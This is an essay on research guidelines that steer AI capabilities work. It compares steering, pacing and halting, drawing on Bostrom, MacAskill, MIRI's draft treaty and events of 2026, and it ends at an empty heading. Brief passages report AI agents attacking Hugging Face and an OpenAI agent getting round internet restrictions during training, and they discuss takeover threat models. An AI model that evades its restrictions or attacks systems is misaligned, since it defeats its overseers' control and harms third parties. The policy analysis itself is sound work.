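# Research guidelines that steer AI capabilities work, and the case for changing its direction rather than halting it

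## What research guidelines for AI are and where the idea came from

A research guideline for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published recommendation on which lines of research to pursue, which to avoid and which to handle with care. It has no legal force of its own. Some people who fear that advanced AI could do severe harm propose such guidelines for the work that makes AI systems more capable, because they expect researchers to be more willing to change what they work on than to stop.

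Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The first is defined by its effects and the second by its aims, so the same project can be both. For example, a team may train a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully only to reduce harmful answers, but the training will probably also make the chatbot more useful to customers. An advance in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research is called a capability externality.

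A research line is a body of work with a shared method or aim, such as training models to reason in text before they answer. Guidelines apply to research lines because judging AI as a whole would not help a researcher choose between options, and once a paper is finished, it is too late to change the work.

Steering means changing which lines of research get done, whatever the total amount of research. A foundation steers when it moves its funding from software that acts unattended to software that answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities (those of the most capable current systems) advance, without stopping them. Governments would be pacing if they let companies double the computing power of their largest training runs at most once a year. Halting means stopping frontier capabilities research for a set time or until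 stated conditions are met. A ban on training any model larger than those that already exist, until independent inspectors agree that people can control the next one, would be a halt. These policies overlap at the edges. For example, a government that outlaws one line of research and leaves the rest alone is steering by force of law.

Research on software that finds security holes in other software illustrates how a guideline differs from other kinds of rule. An ethics code governs conduct, and might require researchers to test their tool only on machines whose owners have agreed. A publication rule governs disclosure, and might require them to withhold a working attack until the vendor has fixed the hole. A law can require a licence for the whole activity and penalise those who work without one. A research guideline addresses the earlier choice of whether to build tools that find holes at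 all, or to build tools that repair them first. A researcher could obey every ethics code and publication rule in the field and still spend a career on a line of research that a guideline warns against. A guideline that is not binding in itself can also become so if a funder makes it a condition of grants or a company writes it into internal policy.

### Differential technological development

Attempts to steer technology towards protection are much older than AI. Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that one of the earliest may have been made by the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

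The modern term dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, though Michael Nielsen (2024) notes that the concept did not originate there. Bostrom started from the premise that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, which he later generalised as the technological completion conjecture. Bans are hard to enforce because the world contains many autonomous powers, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

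On this view, people can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, which builds devices at the scale of atoms, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means of attack. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they came from countries identified as responsible.

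Slowing things down is half of the definition. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom argued for temporary limits on the uses of advanced nanotechnology, backed by monitoring and, if all persuasion failed, by force against states that refused to join. The *Differential progress* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the proposal as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. That leaves room for restricting particular technologies, and so for much of what advocates of halting want.

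The 2002 paper also placed superintelligence, a system far beyond human intellectual ability, among the technologies to hasten. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other risks, for instance by shortening the period between dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences. The main exception was that if it mattered for superintelligence to come from uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. Ranking technologies under the principle therefore requires a factual judgement about which ones protect against which, and a change in that judgement can reverse the advice.

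### From technologies to ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in 2012. They thought that a good outcome depended on solving problems in decision theory (the study of rational choice) and value theory (the study of what is good). Because such solutions are not technologies in the ordinary sense, they recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this meant that scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that people could build safe superhuman systems before they could build superhuman systems of just any kind.

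*Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, compares what developers need to build safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as able as people across most intellectual work. Both require the ability to build an AGI, but a safe one also requires a theory of how to make it safe. Capabilities research without matching safety research therefore brings unsafe AGI closer while the theory needed for safe AGI is still missing. This is a good argument for funding safety research, but it is less help in choosing between two lines of capabilities research, since both add to the ability to build AGI.

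Other writers broadened the idea. Brian Tomasik tentatively proposed speeding up the social sciences and cosmopolitanism relative to technology in general. In a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird classed differential technological development as part of differential intellectual progress, which he classed as part of differential progress, a category that also includes political and cultural change. His caution that reducing risk does not always do good on balance applies directly to research guidelines. Slowing a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives would count as differential progress, but it could still be a mistake.

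### Regulating research and giving it up

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy sorted proposals for social action under five headings: do nothing, integrate AGI with society, regulate research, enhance human capabilities, and relinquish the technology. They discussed differential progress under regulation, and put proposals to outlaw AGI or the production of more powerful computer hardware under relinquishment. The distinction between regulation and relinquishment still organises the debate.

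They generally supported regulation, though they were unsure which form would work best. They rejected relinquishment as unviable, mainly because no society had ever successfully given up a general, multi-use technology for good. That is weaker evidence against halting than it first appears, because a halt can be temporary, ending on a fixed date or once stated conditions are met.

The categories of relinquishment and regulation also overlapped. Under relinquishment, Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the inventor Ray Kurzweil's support for "fine-grained relinquishment", which would steer research by banning some dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continued. Under regulation, they described a proposal for review boards like those that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. These boards would encourage research on safety measures and restrict AGI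 research, through measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. A research guideline sorts research as such a board would, but without the power to forbid it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the sorting is the hard part. Better communication networks might make AGI more dangerous by letting it reach more machines, or the world might already be so networked that further advances would mostly make the networks more resistant to attack. Some writers thought AGI development was dangerous until philosophers and scientists had worked out which designs were safe. Others wanted to invest in it immediately, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. Their survey still gives a strong reason to attempt the judgement early. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that research might show whole classes of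 AGI design to be fundamentally unsafe, and that it would be better to learn this before anyone had invested heavily in those designs.

Up to this point the idea had circulated mainly among people concerned with existential risk. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 ARCHES report, which assessed individual directions in AI research, also came from those circles. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) was written for a broader research and policy audience. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced the paper, they described it as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. They took as their model climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others to limit a known harm.

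Sandbrink and colleagues named three kinds of technology that can lower the risk from another technology. For AI, a defensive technology might be software that detects AI-driven attacks, and a safety technology might be a method that makes a model's safeguards harder to break. A substitute does the same job as the risky technology with less danger. Guidelines for capabilities research mostly promote substitutes, because researchers who follow them still build useful systems, but in a different way.

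*Differential technology development* set two conditions for the idea to be useful in practice. People must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and they must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded only that both are "sometimes viable". They also came to claim less for the idea. An early abstract of the paper offered a "responsible innovation principle", while the abstract of the revised preprint offers one lens for generating options, which policymakers should then weigh more broadly. The group also changed the name in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

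### Who reads a guideline, and what has to follow

Sandbrink and colleagues wrote for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. A guideline for AI research also addresses individual researchers, and its readers control different things. University researchers have some freedom to choose topics, within the limits of their grants and computers. Company researchers are closer to the frontier but work on programmes that someone else has approved; they can argue for a different line of research, ask for a transfer or resign. Managers assign staff and computing power. Funders can act before a project exists, but they have little influence over a company that gets its money from investment and sales.

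As of late 2026, a handful of companies do most of the frontier work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers. Training at this scale takes data centres that a university department can't afford. Academic research still supplies methods, tests and trained people, but a guideline that persuaded only academics would not affect the largest training runs. This concentration means there are fewer managers to convince, but those managers are also watching their rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy recorded the worry that each developer will take a risk, reasoning that someone else might otherwise take it first.

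For a guideline to reduce risk, five things have to hold:

1. The writers judge the line correctly. The work they advise against must really be more dangerous than the work they recommend in its place.
2. The text does not help the wrong readers. A list of lines to avoid because they are powerful could serve as a list of opportunities for someone indifferent to the danger. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.
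3. Researchers are convinced. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that even binding rules may prove ineffective if developers privately think the fears overblown and follow only the letter, and a guideline has no binding force to fall back on.
4. The convinced researchers move. They may lack the money, the post or the permission to do so.
5. The move changes the outcome. If someone equally able fills the empty place, which is known as replacement, the old line goes on much as before.

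All five conditions may not hold together even if each is fairly likely to. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.168). The 70 per cent is purely illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how much harm each kind of failure does. If researchers ignore a guideline, or others replace those who follow it, the result is mostly wasted effort. A text that informs a reckless reader does harm even if nobody else acts on it. If the original judgement was wrong, success at the later steps makes matters worse, because the guideline moves able people onto the more dangerous line of research.

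## Why changing the direction of research may be easier than stopping it

A guideline that depends on five separate conditions is worth writing only if the alternatives are even harder. The argument that halting is harder has four premises. First, people will eventually develop any important technology that is feasible, so stopping a line of research only delays it. Second, when a researcher quits, someone else takes the job. Third, researchers and companies give up less by changing direction than by stopping. Fourth, steering can do some good without everyone's agreement, while a halt may fail if even one capable country doesn't join.

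### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave a precise version of the claim about eventual development, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding can bring a capability forward, but neglected capabilities still arrive later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route require very little effort.

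Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues. The second outcome is the goal of a lasting ban on superintelligence. The conjecture is therefore a prediction that such bans will fail, and anyone who cites it against a particular ban still has to explain why that ban would fail.

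Even if the conjecture is true, people can still influence when a technology arrives. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that funders can also affect who develops it and in what context. He also noticed a double standard in the same passage. Scientists often say that cutting a field's funding is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the same work, but they almost never say that increasing it is futile, although the same reasoning applies. *Differential technological development*, an introductory post on the EA Forum, reproduces the passage.

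A temporary halt also changes the timing, so the conjecture is a reason to doubt only permanent bans. The case for steering research rather than halting it temporarily has to rest on the other premises.

### Replacement, cost and agreement

Replacing a researcher who quits can cancel the whole effect of her leaving research, but only part of the effect of her changing direction. Suppose she resigns from a company because she thinks her work is dangerous, and the company replaces her with someone equally able. The dangerous work continues as before whatever she does next, but if she moves to protective work instead of leaving research altogether, that work gains a researcher.

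People can also use the likelihood of being replaced as an excuse for doing harmful work. Bostrom imagined a technology that gives its inventors and their country a small benefit, B, and imposes a larger harm, H, on everybody. Even a largely altruistic person might develop it, reasoning that the harm will happen anyway and their own country may as well benefit. This reasoning works only if someone else is almost certain to develop the technology. If H is 100 times B and there is a 95 per cent chance that someone else would do the work, refusing still prevents an expected harm of 5B, while the person's own side gives up B.

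Researchers who leave frontier AI work would probably be only partly replaced, because few people can do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts their number at thousands or tens of thousands. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that advocates a halt.

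The claim that changing direction is easier than stopping is most plausible for individuals. A researcher who stops gives up a salary and a career, while one who changes topic may keep both. Stopping may also be harder politically. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation against AGI research to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that the attempt would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Grace replied that many AI researchers share the worry, citing a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity.

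A company loses little by dropping an experimental project for an equally promising one. But if the dangerous work is also its most profitable product, being told to build something else is not much better than being told to stop.

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Steering research does not need a minimum level of international agreement to be useful, because a tool for detecting AI-driven attacks can protect people even in countries whose own researchers ignored the guideline.

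But incomplete restraint can be useful too. Nielsen compared bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggested that opponents of nuclear power had stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology just by making them expensive to develop. Grace similarly complained that people debating AI treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

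### MacAskill's proposal

Most plans for an international AI project would give the project control of all frontier development. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short Forethought note that he described as work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that such a monopoly would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. He proposed limiting the capabilities that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally beneficial, and encouraging those that help people deal with the risks.

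MacAskill considered the ability to do AI research the most worrying AI capability, because AI that fully automated the research could make progress too fast for people to respond. He would give the international project a monopoly only over training runs that exceed a threshold of computing power and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Trusted companies might get permission for large runs if they accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, the law could forbid systems that improve that automation and require no permission for the rest, which he thought less restrictive but riskier.

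He expected the rule to be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such runs. Supervisors could work inside those companies or audit a model's capabilities periodically during training. The companies could still earn large profits from other kinds of AI, and would risk severe penalties if they cheated. He also didn't think the law needed a perfect definition of the forbidden capabilities, since laws against financial fraud work without specifying every form of fraud.

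The capabilities to encourage include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid teaching, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for them through grants, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard once someone makes it. MacAskill thought that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they received the benefits of such systems. A country can also benefit when a rival has some of these capabilities. For example, if both sides have an AI that is good at finding acceptable treaties, both may gain.

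MacAskill acknowledged that the rule might miss a dangerous capability, and that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it had a prohibited one. The permitted and prohibited capabilities are also hard to separate in practice. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. A model that programs well enough to sell is likely to be useful for building its successor. A strict version of the rule would therefore probably cut into one of the industry's main products, making the proposal much less acceptable to industry than MacAskill hoped.

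### A numerical example

Here is an example with invented numbers. A dangerous capability needs 100 units of research and gets 20 a year, so it arrives after 5 years. Protection against it needs 60 units and gets 6 a year, so the protection arrives after 10 years. People therefore face the danger without protection for 5 years.

| Policy | Danger arrives (years) | Protection arrives (years) | Years without protection |
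|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Move 2 units a year to protection, all leavers replaced | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Move 2 units a year to protection, no leavers replaced | 5.6 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Halt only dangerous work for 5 years | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Halt both kinds of work for 5 years | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Moving 2 units a year raises protective work to 8 units a year, so the 60 units needed would take 7.5 years. This halves the gap even if companies replace everyone who leaves, provided they don't hire the replacements from protective work. Steering could close the gap completely, but the field would have to move 6 units a year if companies replaced everyone who left, or 3.75 if they replaced no one.

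Halting only dangerous work closes the gap between the two arrivals, while halting all work delays both by 5 years without shortening the gap. Governments might still make good use of the extra time.

However, halting is harder to achieve. Suppose a selective halt has a 50 per cent chance of success and changes nothing if it fails. The expected gap is 2.5 years, the same as for steering that is certain to work. If steering might also fail, a halt that is half as likely to succeed still produces the same expected gap.

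This equality holds only if harm grows in proportion to the length of the gap. Suppose instead that each unprotected year carries a 20 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Steering that is certain to work then leaves a 43 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 34 per cent for the halt that may fail, because closing the whole gap reduces the risk by more than twice as much as closing half of it. But if the damage accumulates and each unprotected year is worse than the one before, steering that is certain to work is the better choice.

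Protective research may also advance the dangerous line of research. The size of this effect, called a capability externality, is hard to measure. Suppose that each unit of protective work adds half a unit to dangerous work, and that the original 20 units a year already include this effect from existing protective work. After steering, dangerous work proceeds at 21 units a year and the gap is 2.7 years. If each unit of protective work adds a full unit, the gap is 3 years. Steering would stop helping only if the spillover reached ten units for each unit moved. But the danger would arrive sooner, after 4.5 years in the one-for-one case, leaving less time for laws and other preparations outside research. Spillover also weakens a selective halt. At half a unit, the dangerous line would keep advancing slowly during the halt and arrive 9 months before the protection.

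Capabilities work can also help protective research. One objection to slowing AI that Grace collected is that safety work may be most useful just before developers build the risky system. If protective research ran at half speed during the halt because researchers had no new systems to study, protection would take 12.5 years. A fully successful halt would then leave a gap of 2.5 years, no better than steering.

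### The case for halting

Advocates of halting have most reason to reject this example's figure of 60 units for protection. Scher and colleagues worry most about artificial superintelligence that pursues its own aims. Such a system's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numerical weights set by an automated process, not from instructions that developers write by hand. Nobody can adjust those weights to give the system a particular goal or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. The system could permanently disempower humanity, and people would then have no second attempt at controlling it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, given how strictly the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

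The MIRI draft doubts that defensive technology would be enough. Biological weapons may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Software may eventually become secure, but AI will probably be able to attack some critical systems before anyone has strengthened them. If protection in the invented example needed 600 units instead of 60, it would take 100 years, or 75 with steering. A 5-year halt would hardly help either. The draft therefore sets no fixed end date for a halt and allows it to last decades. The conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (alignment is the task of giving AI systems aims that people would endorse) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

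The draft treaty would put a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of the halt. The coalition would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025, and would inspect and approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (advanced AI chips), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

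Limits on computing power would not last without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computing needed by a factor of 7 on its own. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general training methods, training that escapes monitoring, and more efficient AI chips.

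The treaty also permits and encourages work on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It therefore combines a selective halt with steering, which makes it closer to MacAskill's proposal than it first appears. Both would ban the most dangerous work by law and allow the rest. But MIRI would ban research that advances general ability towards superintelligence, which covers far more of what frontier companies now do than MacAskill's ban would.

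Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI report, compared a halt with three other futures. They rated the risks of loss of control, misuse and war under a halt as low, and the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium. For a world of light regulation like the present one, they rated loss of control and misuse as high. The ratings are their own judgements, and they conceded that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. They also made a more modest recommendation, an "off switch" consisting of the inspectors, laws and technical controls that would let governments halt AI if they later chose to. Someone who prefers steering for now could also support this.

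### Past restraint and the logic of racing

In her essay, Grace counts both steering and halting as ways of slowing down dangerous AI. Her definition includes moving people and money from riskier work to other work, and stopping whole categories of work until they are safe. She had no strong view on which measures to take, but objected that people willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed coordination between countries as too ambitious.

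To show that restraint is ordinary, she listed valuable technologies that she thought people had developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Without any explicit agreement, many countries have held back from human cloning and editing the genes of embryos. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

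These cases support selective restraint better than a general halt. Biologists gave up particular experiments and carried on with genetics, and doctors went on developing other vaccines. Grace also pointed out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, which suggests that economic forces are weaker than people assume. However, rich companies are now racing to develop advanced AI, which was not true of penicillin in 1930.

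Grace used simple games to question whether racing is rational. In an ordinary arms race, each player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is always the better choice. Grace then supposed that any building brings a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. Building alone now loses 1 unit on average, so a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. If the rival builds, holding back loses 10 units and building loses 6. Each player does best by copying the other, so treaty inspections would be valuable because they would show each player what the other is doing.

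Grace acknowledged that the payoffs are arbitrary, but the result depends on them. With her numbers, a side gains by building while the other holds back whenever the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, so MIRI's figure of 10 per cent would produce an ordinary arms race. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk is enough for each side to hold back if the other does.

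Another of her models supports the case for steering. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of its safety work also benefits the other side. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into capabilities. The player's best response is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. A player can do this without any agreement.

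### When standing still is dangerous

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their treaty. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the treaty's powers to track chips and researchers. They answer that racing to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, possibly in the hands of one to ten people.

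A more general objection is that a halt prolongs dangers that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a work of economic theory, studied an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. In the simplest case, the risk of catastrophe in any year depends only on the level of technology. Total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each level:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / g(A) dA

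Here δ(A) is the risk per year at technology level A, and g(A) is the speed at which technology advances from that level. Doubling the speed at every level halves the total risk. For example, if the annual risk is 0.2 per cent, a world that takes 50 years to pass through a range of technology levels has about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one that takes 25 years has about a 5 per cent chance. Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

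The invented example shows the same effect. If both lines move twice as fast, the danger arrives after 2.5 years and the protection after 5, so the gap halves. Halting both lines leaves the gap unchanged and prolongs the world's exposure to other risks. This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against steering or a halt limited to dangerous AI research, because both of those change the balance between sectors.

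Trammell and Aschenbrenner also made exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration directly increases risk. MIRI fears a situation close to these exceptions. If the main risk comes from the single step of creating superintelligence before anyone can control it, reaching that step sooner does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued for speed on different grounds. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, and compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Häggström,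 a critic of the race to superintelligence, described the paper's position as accelerationism and called it abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. Someone now alive may reasonably accept a large gamble for a much longer life, but future generations would lose little if superintelligence came a few decades later.

### Pauses and pacing in 2026

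A change in Anthropic's policy supports the claim that companies will not stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the argument from replacement applied to a company, which holds that stopping achieves little if a rival is about to do the same work.

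Yet companies did stop some of their work that summer. After OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

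These pauses show that a frontier company can interrupt valuable work even while its rivals continue. But they were selective, they followed failures in the companies' own security, and the companies presented them as interruptions. No company gave up a line of research, so the pauses are weak evidence for both steering and a long halt. Rivals also kept releasing news of their own work. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, while OpenAI's pause was still recent news, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

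Some executives now want AI companies to slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Pacing depends on rivals much as halting does, and so far companies have made firm promises only about steps they can take alone.

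The US government has shown little interest in enforcing a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The same day, he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). This agreement is far from joint inspections of data centres, although MIRI's staged version of its treaty also begins with confidence-building measures.

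Neither MIRI's treaty nor the restrictive half of MacAskill's proposal can start until governments are willing to enforce limits, but researchers and funders can follow a guideline in the meantime. Delay also makes a later halt harder. The MIRI draft focuses on new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. If existing models can do such research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

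## How to judge whether a line of research should be encouraged or avoided

The case for steering assumes that someone can tell dangerous research from protective research. In the last section's numerical example, that distinction was given. People who write a real guideline have to work it out, usually before a line of research has produced many results. Many lines are also partly dangerous and partly protective.

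### What a judge needs to know

At least six questions matter, and a mistaken answer to any of them can reverse the advice:

- What would the line enable AI systems to do? Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so it isn't enough to ask whether a line leads towards AGI.
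- How general are those capabilities? A better way to predict floods mostly helps to predict floods, but a better way to train any neural network also improves the networks that someone might use to design pathogens.
- How soon would it succeed? Protection is of little use if it arrives after the danger.
- Who would do the work anyway? If companies already have strong commercial reasons to pursue a line, one researcher more or less makes little difference to it.
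- What does it do for safety? It might, for instance, help people notice that a model is misbehaving, or make its safeguards harder to break.
- Which other lines does it open up? Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later used them to train large neural networks.

The answers have to be weighed together. A very dangerous line of research that every large company is pursuing may deserve less attention in a guideline than a moderately dangerous one that depends on three university groups.

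The question about safety also has no single answer, because people worry about different harms. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers mean by AI alignment: making systems reliable at the tasks people give them, keeping them from worsening harmful social trends, and keeping them from taking control away from people. Work that stops chatbots from inventing facts makes them more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But someone who fears a takeover may object that it makes the systems more competent, and that a model that understands its own situation better could be better at deceiving its overseers. *Position* does not measure this trade-off and lists it as a question for future research. Until someone answers it, a guideline on such work has to state which harm it is meant to prevent.

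### Surveys and scores

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger examined 29 directions of AI research, including explaining what AI systems do, learning people's preferences, and letting several parties share control over a running system. They grouped these by how many people and AI systems are involved, and by whether the research helps people understand, instruct or control the systems. For each direction, they described a scenario in which it would help, cited existing work, and discussed possible harmful side effects. They included directions that might do harm because, they wrote, leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document".

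Critch and Krueger thought it very difficult to forecast whether a given research direction would increase risk, but they hoped that researchers who kept the side effects in mind could steer their work in a safer direction as it progressed. So they described the side effects as possible, declined to rank the directions, and called their method highly rudimentary. This makes the survey more useful to a researcher already working in one of these areas than to a funder choosing between two of them.

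In a later post, Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 on three criteria: how much new contributions would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, how much a researcher would learn from the area, and how neglected it was or would become. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
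|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects of AI actions | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
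| Reinforcement learning with many agents | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The high scores for accountability and interpretability reflect a theory about regulation. Critch expected governments and the public to demand more of AI companies over the following 10 to 30 years, and thought companies could more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if nobody had worked out how to meet it. Technical research could therefore make a law politically viable before anyone proposed it. Experiments on the safety of a particular model would not detect this benefit.

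Readers disputed the score for robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those of its training. Critch reasoned that companies need reliable products, so they already have plenty of incentive to do this research. He expected further progress mostly to bring release dates forward. One reader replied that this assumes companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If they instead weigh reliability against speed and release once the combination is good enough, robustness research would also make the released systems more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

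So the disagreement was partly about how companies decide when to release a product, which people could study. A score of 1 out of 10 doesn't show this. If a guideline includes the reasons for its verdicts, readers can find the step they disagree with, and the writers can correct that step when evidence arrives.

### Capability externalities

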